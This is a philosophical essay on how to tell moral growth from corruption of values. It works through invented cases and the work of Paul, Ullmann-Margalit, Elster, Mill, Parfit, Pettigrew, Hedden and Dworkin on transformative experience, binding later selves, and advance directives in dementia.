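# Telling Moral Growth from Corrupted Values: How to Judge Changes of Value Produced by Reflection

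## What is the difference between moral growth and corrupted values?

A person's values are what they care about for its own sake, together with the moral judgements that guide that care. Reflection means changing or confirming one's values by thinking, learning, imagining, arguing or trying out ways of living. Someone who reflects for long enough may come to hold values they once rejected. Such a change is moral growth if it makes their values better, and philosophers call it moral progress when it happens in a group or society. A change is corruption if it makes values worse or replaces them illegitimately, even if the person approves of it afterwards. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change an improvement, and the dispute belongs partly to ethics and partly to metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

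### Mira and Tomas

Two invented cases show the difficulty. Mira grew up in a close community and learned to care only about her own people. She knew that strangers and animals suffer, but their suffering didn't matter to her. She then spent two years reading widely and arguing with anyone willing, and came to care about strangers and animals for their own sake.

Tomas starts roughly where Mira finishes. He joins a study circle whose members read together several evenings a week and pay him close attention. After two years, he cares only about them. He still knows how people elsewhere live and die, but it no longer matters to him.

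Before they changed, Mira would have rejected her current values as disloyal, and Tomas would have rejected his as callous. Both now approve of their new values and can argue for them. Mira argues that pain is no less bad when it happens to someone she has never met, and that she used to mistake habit for duty. Tomas argues that concern spread over billions of people requires nothing of anyone, that real obligations come from a shared life, and that he used to mistake guilt for duty.

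A test of moral growth might depend only on whether the earlier self would have accepted the outcome, whether the later self accepts it, and whether the later self can argue for it. Any such test must give the same result for Mira and Tomas, because the answers for both are no, yes and yes. Both have grown if the later self's approval is enough, and neither has if the earlier self's consent is necessary. Requiring that consent would also mean that nobody can ever grow into a value they first found repellent. The later self's arguments add little, because people often reason to defend what they already feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* surveys psychological research on this habit.

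Many people will still immediately say that Mira has grown and Tomas has not. They may be reacting to the study circle, which sounds a little like a cult. We can test this by swapping the settings, so that Mira's concern widens inside an attentive circle and Tomas's narrows while he reads and argues on his own. Anyone whose verdict stays the same was judging the outcome, using values that Mira now shares.

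Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about ethics, makes the same point about whole societies. It is trivial that past values have moved towards modern ones, since the people who call this movement progress hold the values it produced. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, contains a good example. MacAskill suggests judging moral theories partly by their bold predictions, as one judges scientific theories. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill do well on this test because they argued for women's education and right to vote against the common sense of their day, while Immanuel Kant does worse because he thought that women had no place in civil society. But these judgements use present-day values as the standard,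 so an opponent of women's suffrage would rank Kant above Bentham and Mill.

It may still be right to call Mira's change "growth." But the word expresses a judgment based on the speaker's own values, and a member of Tomas's circle can apply it to Tomas just as confidently.

### What counts as a change of values

People can start to act and speak differently while their values stay the same. In an example from Forethought, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, so they would agree if they came to expect the same ones. Similarly, if Mira had always cared about all suffering but believed that fish feel nothing, learning otherwise would have corrected a factual mistake without changing her values. The test for a change in values is whether the person's concern changes even when their factual beliefs are held fixed. Mira's does, because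 she always knew that strangers suffer. The test can be hard to apply to real cases. A visit to a slaughterhouse gives the visitor information and also moves them, and it may be unclear afterwards whether the information or the emotion changed their concern.

Mira's change also differs from a change of taste. Someone who stops liking coffee does not usually think they were wrong to like it, and would not much mind if a pill had caused the change. Mira thinks she was wrong, and she would refuse a pill that returned her to indifference.

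People can also get better at living up to values they already hold. In a list of types of moral progress reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell separate better compliance with valid norms from better moral concepts or a better understanding of who matters morally. Moral understanding can improve without better compliance. For example, many people in Western societies now find factory farming hard to justify, yet most still eat its products. If Tomas had always believed that he should give money to distant strangers, and had finally begun to do it, he would have improved without any change in his values.

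Random drift is harder to recognise, because each step can feel like an insight. Forethought describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. People who start from the same place are still close together after a few steps, but after many miles small differences in direction have put them far apart. On this account, none of them need be heading towards better values, though drift can improve someone's values by luck.

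Whether a lucky improvement counts as growth depends on whether we judge the result or the process that produced it, and these two judgments can conflict in other cases too. Suppose someone had hypnotised the younger Mira into caring about strangers. Her values might be better, but the hypnotist would still have replaced them illegitimately. By the definitions given at the start, the change would be both growth and corruption. Much of the disagreement about tests of moral growth is about which of these two verdicts should count for more.

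### Four kinds of answer

One kind of answer relies only on endorsement, meaning a person's considered approval of a value or of the process that produced it. It picks out a particular self whose approval counts, which might be Mira before the change, Mira after it, or an imaginary Mira who knows every relevant fact. Philosophers are drawn to the imaginary Mira because the two actual ones contradict each other, and Tomas's earlier and later selves do so in exactly the same way.

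Others look at how the change came about. They ask whether anyone in the circle lied to Tomas or kept critics away from him, and whether he could have slowed down or left. If the procedure was bad, his new values are suspect whatever they are. According to pure proceduralism, the strictest version of this view, a change is progress because the right procedure produced it, and there is no independent standard for judging the result. Its defenders must then accept that Tomas has grown if the circle was honest and open.

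Someone who believes in moral truths would say that values improve when the judgements in them come closer to the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer thinks that careful reasoning leads people away from loyalty to their own group and towards equal consideration of everyone's interests. If he is right, Mira has discovered a moral truth. But someone who believes in moral truths could also think that our companions have special claims on us, and that Tomas discovered this. So this answer needs an account of how people recognise moral truths.

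The remaining answer comes from pragmatists, who treat morality as a social technology that people developed to live together. A change is progress if it solves the problems of living together better than what came before. Progress needs no final goal, and Philip Kitcher, a leading defender of this approach, speaks of "progress from" rather than "progress to". Mira's wider concern gives her a way to answer outsiders whose complaints her community used to ignore. Tomas's change gives the people he once helped a new reason to complain. However, Tomas does rather well if the task is to hold a small group together, so pragmatists have to explain who decides what the task is.

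### What "better" can mean

These answers rest on different views of what a moral judgement is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts, and that at least some of the claims are true. Many add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks of them, and this stronger version of realism is the one that would settle the matter between Mira and Tomas. The addition is awkward to state because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out, the moral status of an act nearly always depends in some way on somebody's mind, including the agent's intentions and the victim's pain. The realist needs the narrower claim that cruelty would not become acceptable even if everyone came to approve of it. "Better" then means more accurate, at least for the judgements that belong to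 a person's values. What the person cares about may not change to match those judgements. Forethought notes that on some versions of realism people could come to believe the correct moral view and be no more inclined to act on it.

Subjectivists think that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's own attitudes. In the simplest version, one outcome is morally better than another if and only if you prefer it. On this view, Mira's change was bad relative to her younger self's preferences and good relative to her older self's, and the same holds for Tomas. There is no further fact about whether either change was good. More refined theories, such as idealizing subjectivism, appeal to what an improved version of the person would value, which at least allows people to be wrong about their own values.

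Constructivists agree with realists that moral questions have correct answers, but hold that a procedure of reasoning, or a certain point of view, makes those answers correct. Similarly, counting the votes in an election makes someone the winner rather than revealing who had already won. On this view, "better" means closer to what the procedure would yield. Kitcher is a pragmatist, but he uses a similar device. He imagines a conversation among everyone a practice affects, all fully informed and sympathetic to one another, and counts a solution as justified if they would all endorse it. The strangers Tomas has dropped would take part in that conversation, and someone would have to speak for animals.

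Expressivists deny that moral judgements describe anything. To judge that eating meat is wrong is to be in a state more like a desire or a plan than a belief about the world. *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2021) gives expressivists a more structured account of "better" than "I prefer it". People hold standards for judging whole moral outlooks, for example that a more informed or more imaginative outlook is to that extent better. On this account, one outlook is better than another according to a third if that verdict follows from the third outlook's standards together with the non-moral facts.

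Unlike the three-fact test, the definition allows for the possibility that the younger Mira held standards favouring the outcome, even though she would have rejected it if someone had described it to her. If she admired people who know a lot and can imagine other lives, and two years of reading made her more like them, then her later outlook is better by her earlier standards, at least in those respects. Tomas's earlier standards might count against his change, if they included hearing from critics and the circle heard from none. The descriptions of the two cases leave out the details needed to tell whether they differ in this way.

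Expressivists also have to explain how a person can be mistaken. Simon Blackburn proposes that when I worry that an opinion of mine is mistaken, I fear that it would not survive if I became, for example, better informed or more coherent. Andy Egan objected that I could then suspect other people, but not myself, of a mistake that would survive every improvement, and he called this asymmetry smug. Gamester replies that when reasonable outlooks disagree at the most basic level, it can be indeterminate which of them is correct. If the older Mira and the older Tomas were both reasonable by every standard they share, an expressivist might have to say the same about them.

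### Judging from inside

Anyone who applies these standards has values that came from upbringing, reading and argument, just as Mira's and Tomas's did. A person whose values have changed may also have changed the standards they would use to judge that change. Moral realism does not remove this difficulty, because a moral truth that is independent of how people form their values helps only someone who can tell when they have reached it. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that deep moral mistakes are easy to make because acting on them produces no empirical feedback, and only more moral reflection can reveal them.

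MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have made the question practical by proposing a "long reflection", which MacAskill described in that 2018 interview and Ord in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Once safe from extinction, humanity would put off irreversible choices until it had worked out what is worth aiming at. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* quotes estimates of how long this would last, ranging from centuries to millions of years. If everyone took part and came out caring about something that people today reject, no one outside the process would be left to judge whether it had gone well.

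The worry is serious, but it does not make every judgement equally arbitrary. People have no standpoint outside their senses either, and they still catch illusions by checking sight against touch. Blackburn uses an image associated with Otto Neurath, of sailors who must repair their boat at sea and stand on one part while they inspect another. A neighbour who shares neither Mira's new values nor Tomas's could still find out whether the circle lied to Tomas, whether he was free to leave, and whether his arguments contradict one another. Treating such findings as important is itself a value judgement, but Mira, Tomas and the neighbour may well all accept it. The neighbour has no comparable way to check whether strangers deserve concern, because Mira and the circle disagree about exactly that.

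## Can the person before or after the change judge it?

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people often cannot foresee what a life-changing experience will be like or what they will care about after it. Her argument mainly gives reason to doubt the earlier self's judgment, but some of her examples also give reason to doubt the later self's. Mira and Tomas may therefore be no better placed than their neighbours to judge their own changes, even though each has lived with both sets of values.

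### Paul's argument

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls this experience epistemically transformative, because Mary could not have known what it was like without having it. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a first child is usually both. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both.

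Paul thinks the usual method of making a careful choice fails for such experiences. The method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a woman gives remaining childless a value of 0, and thinks she has an 80% chance of finding parenthood good and a 20% chance of finding it bad. If good is worth 10 and bad is worth −20, having a child has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so she should have one. If bad is worth −50, the total is −2, so she should not. According to Paul, the woman could only invent these values, because she can't yet know how good or bad parenthood would feel. Cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't need probabilities but still need the values.

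Even if she could fill in the values, she would have to decide whose preferences they should reflect. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. He was glad to have the preferences his earlier self had not wanted. Ullmann-Margalit asks who should judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf. Philosophers have proposed ways to weigh the preferences of a person's different selves, but these do not show which preferences are better.

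The vampire case combines the two problems. Someone offers to turn you into a vampire. You find the idea of drinking blood disgusting, but vampires all say they love being vampires, and you probably would too. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) answers that this testimony is about people like you who have become vampires, and you are not a vampire. She compares it with a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who had one seemed content afterwards, that would be no reason to have one.

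### Big decisions and gradual changes

Ullmann-Margalit described much of this problem decades before Paul, in *Opting*, a yearbook essay from 1984–85. She compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Choosing among identical sweets is a small decision, because you have no reason to prefer any of them. She calls a big decision "opting". It is likely to transform a person's beliefs and desires, and it is irreversible or nearly so. The person knows this, and knows that they have a real choice. The rejected option stays with them, and they may measure the life they chose against it. One of her examples is King Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved.

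Converts change just as deeply, but they typically feel that they have no choice, and they look back on their old life as wrong or wicked. Other people change without realising how much, which Ullmann-Margalit calls "drifting".

Mira and Tomas drifted into their new values more than they opted for them. Tomas accepted an invitation to read with some people one evening, and then accepted another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love in the same way. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor dinner afterward transforms anyone, but decades later the couple have a life together that they could not have imagined beforehand. So there may be no moment at which to apply a test that relies on the earlier self's consent. Nobody asked the younger Tomas whether he wanted to stop caring about strangers, and on any given evening the question would have seemed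 absurd.

Both now talk a little like converts, since each claims they used to be wrong about duty. If people who change this deeply tend to condemn their old values whatever those values were, the condemnation is weak evidence that the old values were wrong.

### Could the earlier self know enough?

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several versions of this reply. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, provides at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy says the same of babysitting or raising a cat. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that we know parents lose sleep and money, and that plenty of childless people know how that feels. Amy Kind thinks the difference between imagining an ordinary new experience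 and imagining a transformative one is a matter of degree, so a person with a good imagination could build on babysitting to imagine parenthood.

Paul answers Harman that if caring for a sibling taught her enough, she had already had the transformative experience, and parenthood would not be a second one. This seems fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever someone predicts their own reaction well, Paul can say that the experience wasn't transformative for them. Paul also says that caring for your own child differs in kind from babysitting, partly because new parents go through hormonal changes that babysitters don't. She doubts that imagination can show someone much about what an experience is like. In her 2019 reply, she gives the example of telling a veteran that you know what it was like to fight in Vietnam because you have seen a graphic film about the war.

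Other critics say that we can choose well without knowing what an experience is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. Paul accepts that such choices can be rational, but says that they aren't based on what the experience will be like, and that people choosing a life want to judge for themselves what it will be like. Villiger's survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), describes a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. People may predict both badly, but the finding suggests that transformative experiences present no special difficulty.

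I think the critics are right about Mira. Before she changed, she knew what it was like to grieve for someone she loved, and she could have imagined feeling the same for a stranger. She would probably have got some of it wrong, but even if she had imagined it perfectly, she could still have thought that grieving for a stranger would be disloyal to her own people. Paul's argument concerns what she calls subjective value, the value of living through something, and her 2015 paper explicitly sets moral considerations aside. The younger Mira disagreed with the older one mainly about what people owe to strangers, and knowing how it feels to care about strangers does not settle that.

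### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* proposes that we choose transformative experiences for the sake of "revelation". Although you can't know whether you will like being a parent, you can know whether you want to discover what it is like and who you would become. It is rational to go ahead if you want to find out, and to stay as you are if you would rather not.

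As Villiger explains, revelation has the same value whether the experience turns out well or badly. So we cannot use it to distinguish growth from corruption. The younger Tomas could have joined the circle to find out what it was like to belong completely to a small group, and the younger Mira could also have started reading for the sake of revelation. Both would have got what they wanted, as would someone who joined a violent gang out of curiosity. Villiger also reports the objection that revelation does not help someone choose between two transformative options. A young person wondering whether to follow Mira or Tomas would discover something either way.

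Paul offered revelation as an account of rational choice, and never claimed it could show that the result was moral growth. Callard, one of the critics Villiger cites, holds that people trying to acquire a new value already partly grasp it.

*Choosing to be changed*, a paper on Paul's proposal, argues that revelation should often carry little weight. Its main example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering working in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and these values give her a reason to go whatever the experience is like. The paper calls the values, commitments and roles she endorses on reflection her practical identity. It adds that she should often be able to justify her choice to the people it affects, and a wish to discover something new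 may not justify it to them.

This is better advice for Julia, whose present values are admirable. The younger Mira also had a practical identity, as a loyal member of her community, and it gave her reasons against doing the reading that changed her. Letting existing commitments decide which changes count as improvements would therefore rule out her change along with Tomas's, just as requiring the earlier self's consent would.

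The earlier self's inexperience is a reason to give its objections less weight, and this applies equally to good changes and bad ones. Some values seem hard to judge without experience. A person who has never listened closely to music, for example, is a poor judge of whether it is worth years of practice. The younger Mira may likewise have been in no position to see the value of caring about strangers. But Tomas's circle can say the same about the younger Tomas, and so can any recruiter who tells people that they will understand once they have joined.

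### Approval caused by the change

The later self has the experience that the earlier self lacked, but the change may itself have produced the later self's approval, as in Paul's lobotomy example. Paul says that if having an experience is what makes you glad you had it, your gladness is not independent evidence that it was right for you. The same problem arises when people use a procedure of reflection to justify that same procedure.

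Jon Elster described a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for cases like this, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have without noticing that this is why they stopped. He distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want less, and from learning. If you move from the country to a city and come to prefer it, you may have learned something about cities, or you may just have got used to living in one. Elster suggested that moving back to the country would show which, because a preference that came from habit should fade, while one that came from knowing both places should last.

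Tomas's argument sounds a bit like the fox's. He could not help billions of people, and he came to think that concern for them requires nothing of anyone. But Mira might also have adapted. If her community had pushed her out before she started reading, she might have turned to strangers because her own people no longer wanted her.

We could try Elster's suggestion by sending Tomas away from the circle for a year. If his old concern returned, that would be evidence that he had adapted to the circle and learned little about what matters. If it didn't return, the result would be much less clear, because damage can also be permanent, as it is after a lobotomy. If Mira became indifferent again after a year among indifferent people, that wouldn't prove much either, since people can lose touch with something they did learn.

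A person's approval of a change can still count in its favour even if the change produced that approval. A parent who is glad to have had a child is usually glad because of the child, and few people think the parent's judgement is worthless for that reason. The lobotomy patient's approval is suspect because the operation also damaged the abilities the patient would need to see what was wrong with it. So we have more reason to trust the later self's approval if those abilities survived the change. We can partly check this without deciding whether the new values are right. For example, we could ask whether Tomas can still follow an argument for helping strangers, or say what would count against his own view.

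### Judges who know both sides

John Stuart Mill proposed a test in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that might seem to avoid both problems. He says the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. He was therefore not proposing a way to settle moral disagreements, but it is natural to extend the test to values by trusting people who know both sides.

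The extended test has a problem because Mira and Tomas both know both sides, and each prefers the one they ended up on. Mill says to follow the majority when qualified judges disagree, but which side has the majority would depend on how many people happened to join circles like Tomas's and whether they were free to change their minds.

Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures later give them up for lower ones. He argues that they lose the capacity for the higher pleasures before they turn entirely to the lower, so they are no longer qualified to compare the two. We might say the same about Tomas. He remembers that he used to lie awake thinking about a famine, but he can no longer feel why anyone would. His memory may not help much, because people partly reconstruct their past feelings from their present attitudes. Even someone who accurately remembers loving a song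 as a teenager may no longer hear what they loved about it.

Anyone can use Mill's reply to disqualify judges who disagree with them. Tomas's friends could say that Mira has lost the capacity for real loyalty, and that she remembers her old community the way he remembers famines. To use the reply fairly, we need some sign, other than disagreement with us, that a person has lost a capacity. We could ask Mira and Tomas to explain the values they gave up, and have people who still hold those values judge the explanations. If Tomas could only describe his old concern as guilt, people who still have that concern would probably not recognise it. A good mimic might pass this test, but failing it would be fairly strong evidence that someone no longer understands what they rejected.

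As far as we know, Mira still loves her own people, so she has added a concern where Tomas has lost one, and she can probably still feel the pull of both sides. I think this counts somewhat in her favour as a judge, even though she no longer knows what it is like for loyalty to be the only thing that matters, which Tomas would say is what she gave up. It doesn't show that her change was growth, because people can also add concerns that they would be better off without. For example, a soldier can come to enjoy killing without losing any of his tenderness towards his friends and his dog.

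### Which later self?

Paul (2022), in *At the Still Point of the Turning World*, discusses a similar case, that of Karl Marlantes, who was a US Marine in Vietnam. A teenage North Vietnamese soldier was throwing grenades at him. Marlantes missed him at first, then killed him with another Marine's help and felt intense pleasure. He didn't feel unhappy about it until much later, and for years he would suddenly see the boy's face, sometimes while driving at night. After returning home, he took a lot of drugs and struggled with post-traumatic stress. He slowly rebuilt his life and became an advocate for changing how the military prepares soldiers and how the country receives them when they come home.

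Paul describes a split between two selves, the recruit who left in 1968 and the veteran who returned. But her account contains at least three later selves who could judge the killing: the Marine on the hill, the man who fell apart at home, and the man who wrote a book about the war decades later. All three had the experience of combat that the recruit lacked.

We can probably set aside the pleasure the Marine felt on the hill. He had just survived a grenade attack and had not had time to consider anything, so his pleasure was not endorsement. But it is unclear how long we should wait before relying on his judgment. When he fell apart at home, he had had more time to think, but he may have been too distressed to judge well. By the time he wrote the book, he had thought about it for longest, and his view was more complicated than regret. According to Paul, he took responsibility for what he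 had done, and his naive patriotism gave way to a more knowing belief in the value of fighting for his country. He also wrote that he struggled to understand how he could love an activity that hurt people so much while really trying to be good.

Most of us would trust the author over the other two, because he had more time and could describe both the pleasure and the horror without denying either. But coming last doesn't make him right, since people can also become harder or more complacent with age. If Marlantes had eventually stopped thinking about the boy, we would not have to conclude that the boy no longer mattered.

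Mira and Tomas have each had two years to change. Mira might decide at sixty that she neglected her parents for the sake of people she never met. Tomas might leave the circle at fifty and be appalled at how little he cared about anyone else, or he might stay until he dies and never regret it. None of these verdicts would settle the matter just because it came later. But a later self can sometimes report something that the self at two years could not have noticed. If Tomas said at fifty that he stopped mentioning strangers because the room went quiet whenever he did, that would be evidence about how he changed, and we could check it with the other members.

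## Can an earlier self bind a later one?

People who expect their values to change can try to prevent their later selves from acting on the new values by signing documents, handing over control of their money or asking friends for promises. These measures might restrain a later self whose values have been corrupted, but they might also restrain one that has learned something.

### The Russian nobleman

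In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals can fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. She promises. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document and says he releases her from her promise.

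The simplest reason for the nobleman's wife to refuse is that she promised. But the person who received a promise can usually cancel it. Parfit allows exceptions. If I ask you never to give me cigarettes, my begging for one later doesn't release you, because addiction clouds my judgement. The middle-aged nobleman has no such impairment, and Parfit supposes that his wife doesn't think he has one.

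Parfit therefore turns to identity. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival consists in bodily and psychological continuity and is by nature a matter of degree, like the survival of a nation. If a man of fifty has few connections of memory, character and intention to himself at twenty-five, it can be natural to call him a later self. The wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the cynic now asking her to break it cannot release her from it. Parfit compares her to someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

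This argument also weakens the young man's position. If the middle-aged man is in the relevant sense someone else, the young man gave away an inheritance that someone else was going to receive. Parfit finds it plausible that I can bind only my present self. The wife has aged too, and if weak connections can dissolve a commitment, hers may no longer bind her. The story works best if she has changed much less than he has. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes such conclusions more plausible, and he denies that it entails them.

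The nobleman could also appeal to what he foresees. In the version in Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he has watched too many young socialists turn bourgeois as they got older. He might add that a man is a poor judge of whether landowners should keep their land when he is about to own some. This gives his wife a reason to distrust his later opinion without assuming that socialism is right. But his earlier opinion may be biased too, because it is easy to be generous with land you don't have yet.

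The later self also has a case, because he is the one who will live without the estates and he may know more. Suppose he has seen peasants on a neighbouring estate receive land and lose it to moneylenders within a few years. If that is all that changed his mind, his values have not changed, and the young man would presumably have wanted his wife to listen. If he has simply come to care less about peasants, she still has to decide whether the earlier self can bind the later one.

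We can check how much of our sympathy for the young man depends on agreeing with him by reversing his politics. Suppose a young aristocrat thinks it his sacred duty to keep the family's land, and fears that his friends at university will turn him into a socialist. He asks his wife to promise that she will never let him give the land away. He does become a socialist, and asks her to release him. The promise, the change of identity and the foresight are the same as before. Anyone who would hold only the first wife to her promise is relying on a view about who should have the land. The peasants may well have a claim to it, but that claim doesn't depend on anyone's promise.

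### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. He combines their values into one decision, so neither the earlier self nor the later one has a veto. Each self has a utility for each outcome, a number measuring how strongly that self values it. For each option, you multiply the utility each self would assign to the resulting life by that self's weight, then add up the results. If you aren't sure what an option will lead to, you also use probabilities, as in the parenthood example.

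Suppose that the younger Tomas had foreseen what the study circle would do to him. Staying as he is scores 8 for his present self and 7 for the future self that staying would produce. Changing scores only 4 for his present self, but 9 for the contented member of the circle he would become. If his present self has weight w, his future self has weight 1 − w, and we leave out his past selves, the totals are:

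Staying: 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w

Changing: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Changing wins if 9 − 5w is greater than 7 + w, which means w is below one third. With equal weights, staying wins by 7.5 to 6.5. If the present self's weight is 0.2, changing wins by 8 to 7.2.

The calculation assumes that the 9 and the 8 are on the same scale. The standard way to measure utility is to assign any two numbers to a person's worst and best outcomes, then place everything else between them by finding out which gambles the person would accept. Each self's scale is therefore arbitrary, and averaging across selves could be like averaging Celsius temperatures with Fahrenheit ones. If the later Tomas's 9 were a 6 on the younger Tomas's scale, changing would score 6 − 2w, which could never be the higher score.

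Pettigrew rejects putting selves on one scale by giving each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. On that scale, a person could raise the utility of a lemon ice cream by imagining ever worse tortures. The economist John Harsanyi suggests asking whether you would rather be your present self in one situation or your future self in another. This requires imagining the future self accurately, which Paul doubts we can do. Pettigrew defends another method related to these, but any method will need some assumption about how two selves compare.

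The weights raise a similar difficulty, because Pettigrew finds very few rational requirements on them. Pettigrew does think equal weights can have ugly results. Imagine you could either fight an oppressive regime or learn to love it. Your past and present selves give life under the regime a 2, but your future self, having learned to love it, would give it a 9. If you fight, the country will become a little less oppressive, and all three selves will give the result a 4. With equal weights, learning to love the regime wins, because it averages about 4.3.

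To avoid this, Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from your present ones. In one of his examples, Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he knows that by retirement he will want to leave the money to his children. The more strongly the older Fernando would object to the gift, the less his objection counts. That seems right for Fernando, but the distance between two sets of values does not show whether the change is for the better. By the same rule, the younger Mira should have discounted the self who cares about strangers, because that self's values are so far from hers.

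Pettigrew also mentions giving no weight to a self with impermissible values, such as one that values the oppression around it. We could use this rule only if we already knew which values are impermissible. Mira and Tomas could have the same four numbers and the same weight, and the method would give them the same advice. It helps people reach a decision when their selves disagree, but someone else has to judge whether one of those selves is corrupt.

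### Do past preferences count at all?

Pettigrew's formula can give weight to past selves, but many philosophers would set that weight at zero. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit wanted to be a poet when he was young, but it is hard to believe that this gave him a reason to write poems after he lost the desire.

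Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and she worked hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she stopped caring much about music and began to care about physics. She now has an invitation to join a band and an offer to study physics, which she owes partly to her schoolwork. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to teach her and hoped that she would go to university. He argues that if Roshni may give weight to her grandmother's wishes, Blandine may give weight to those of the past selves who made sacrifices for her. He then argues that people sometimes owe it to their past selves to give their wishes weight, if they have justly benefited from those selves' sacrifices.

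Blandine's debt gives her old values some influence, but the debt comes from the sacrifices, and she would owe just as much if the values were mistaken. Tomas may owe something to his younger self, who saved up to give money away, but that doesn't show that his younger self was right about strangers.

A more radical view denies that your own past has any special authority. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden argues that what you ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what you believed at other times. He also argues that you should treat your beliefs about your past and future opinions as you treat your beliefs about other people's. In one argument, he imagines a machine that destroys a traveller and creates two exact copies in different cities. We can work out what each copy ought to believe from its evidence, without first deciding whether either is the original traveller.

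Hedden discusses a physicist called Frank who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Hedden thinks Frank is irrational because he has the same evidence all day and so ought to have the same beliefs all day. On this view, different physicists can reasonably disagree only because they have different evidence. This explains Frank's irrationality without a separate requirement that he agree with his earlier self.

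That paper is about beliefs. If we extend its view to values, the nobleman's youthful socialism has no more claim on him than a stranger's would. Hedden thinks we should defer to people we take to be experts, so the nobleman might still learn from his younger self if he decides he was a better judge of justice at twenty-five. But Hedden's explanation of what is wrong with Frank relies on Frank's evidence staying the same. To criticise someone whose values flip every afternoon, a time-slice theorist would need something that supports values the way evidence supports beliefs, or some other requirement on values at a single time.

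Podgorski (2016) rejects the time-slice view and defends requirements that apply across time, focusing on the process by which attitudes change. This seems closer to how people talk about growth, since they usually want to know how someone got from one set of values to another. But it does not restore the earlier self's veto, because a good process can lead to values that the earlier self would have rejected.

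### Advance directives and dementia

Many people try to bind a later self by writing an advance directive, which gives instructions for their medical care in case they become unable to decide. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), argues that others should follow such instructions even if the person who wrote them later wants something different. He distinguishes two reasons for letting people make their own decisions. The first is that they usually know best what is good for them, but this gives little support to an advance directive because people are poor judges of a condition they have never been in. Dworkin prefers the second reason, which is that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. On this view, someone who says how they should be treated if they develop dementia is shaping the end of their life.

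Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man changes his mind while competent and pleads for blood, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary also deranged him, and he demands blood while deranged, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy if he would recover and be appalled. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin's answer depends on whether he was competent when he changed his mind, not on whether his later self would approve.

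Dworkin's best-known example, from his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, is Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. A medical student who met her called her "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing everything except palliative treatment if she developed dementia. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, ask what should happen if she then caught pneumonia that simple antibiotics would cure.

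The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she added that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury will reduce their well-being, and that people with dementia often adapt to a life very different from the one they used to value. Many will have forgotten the values behind their instructions.

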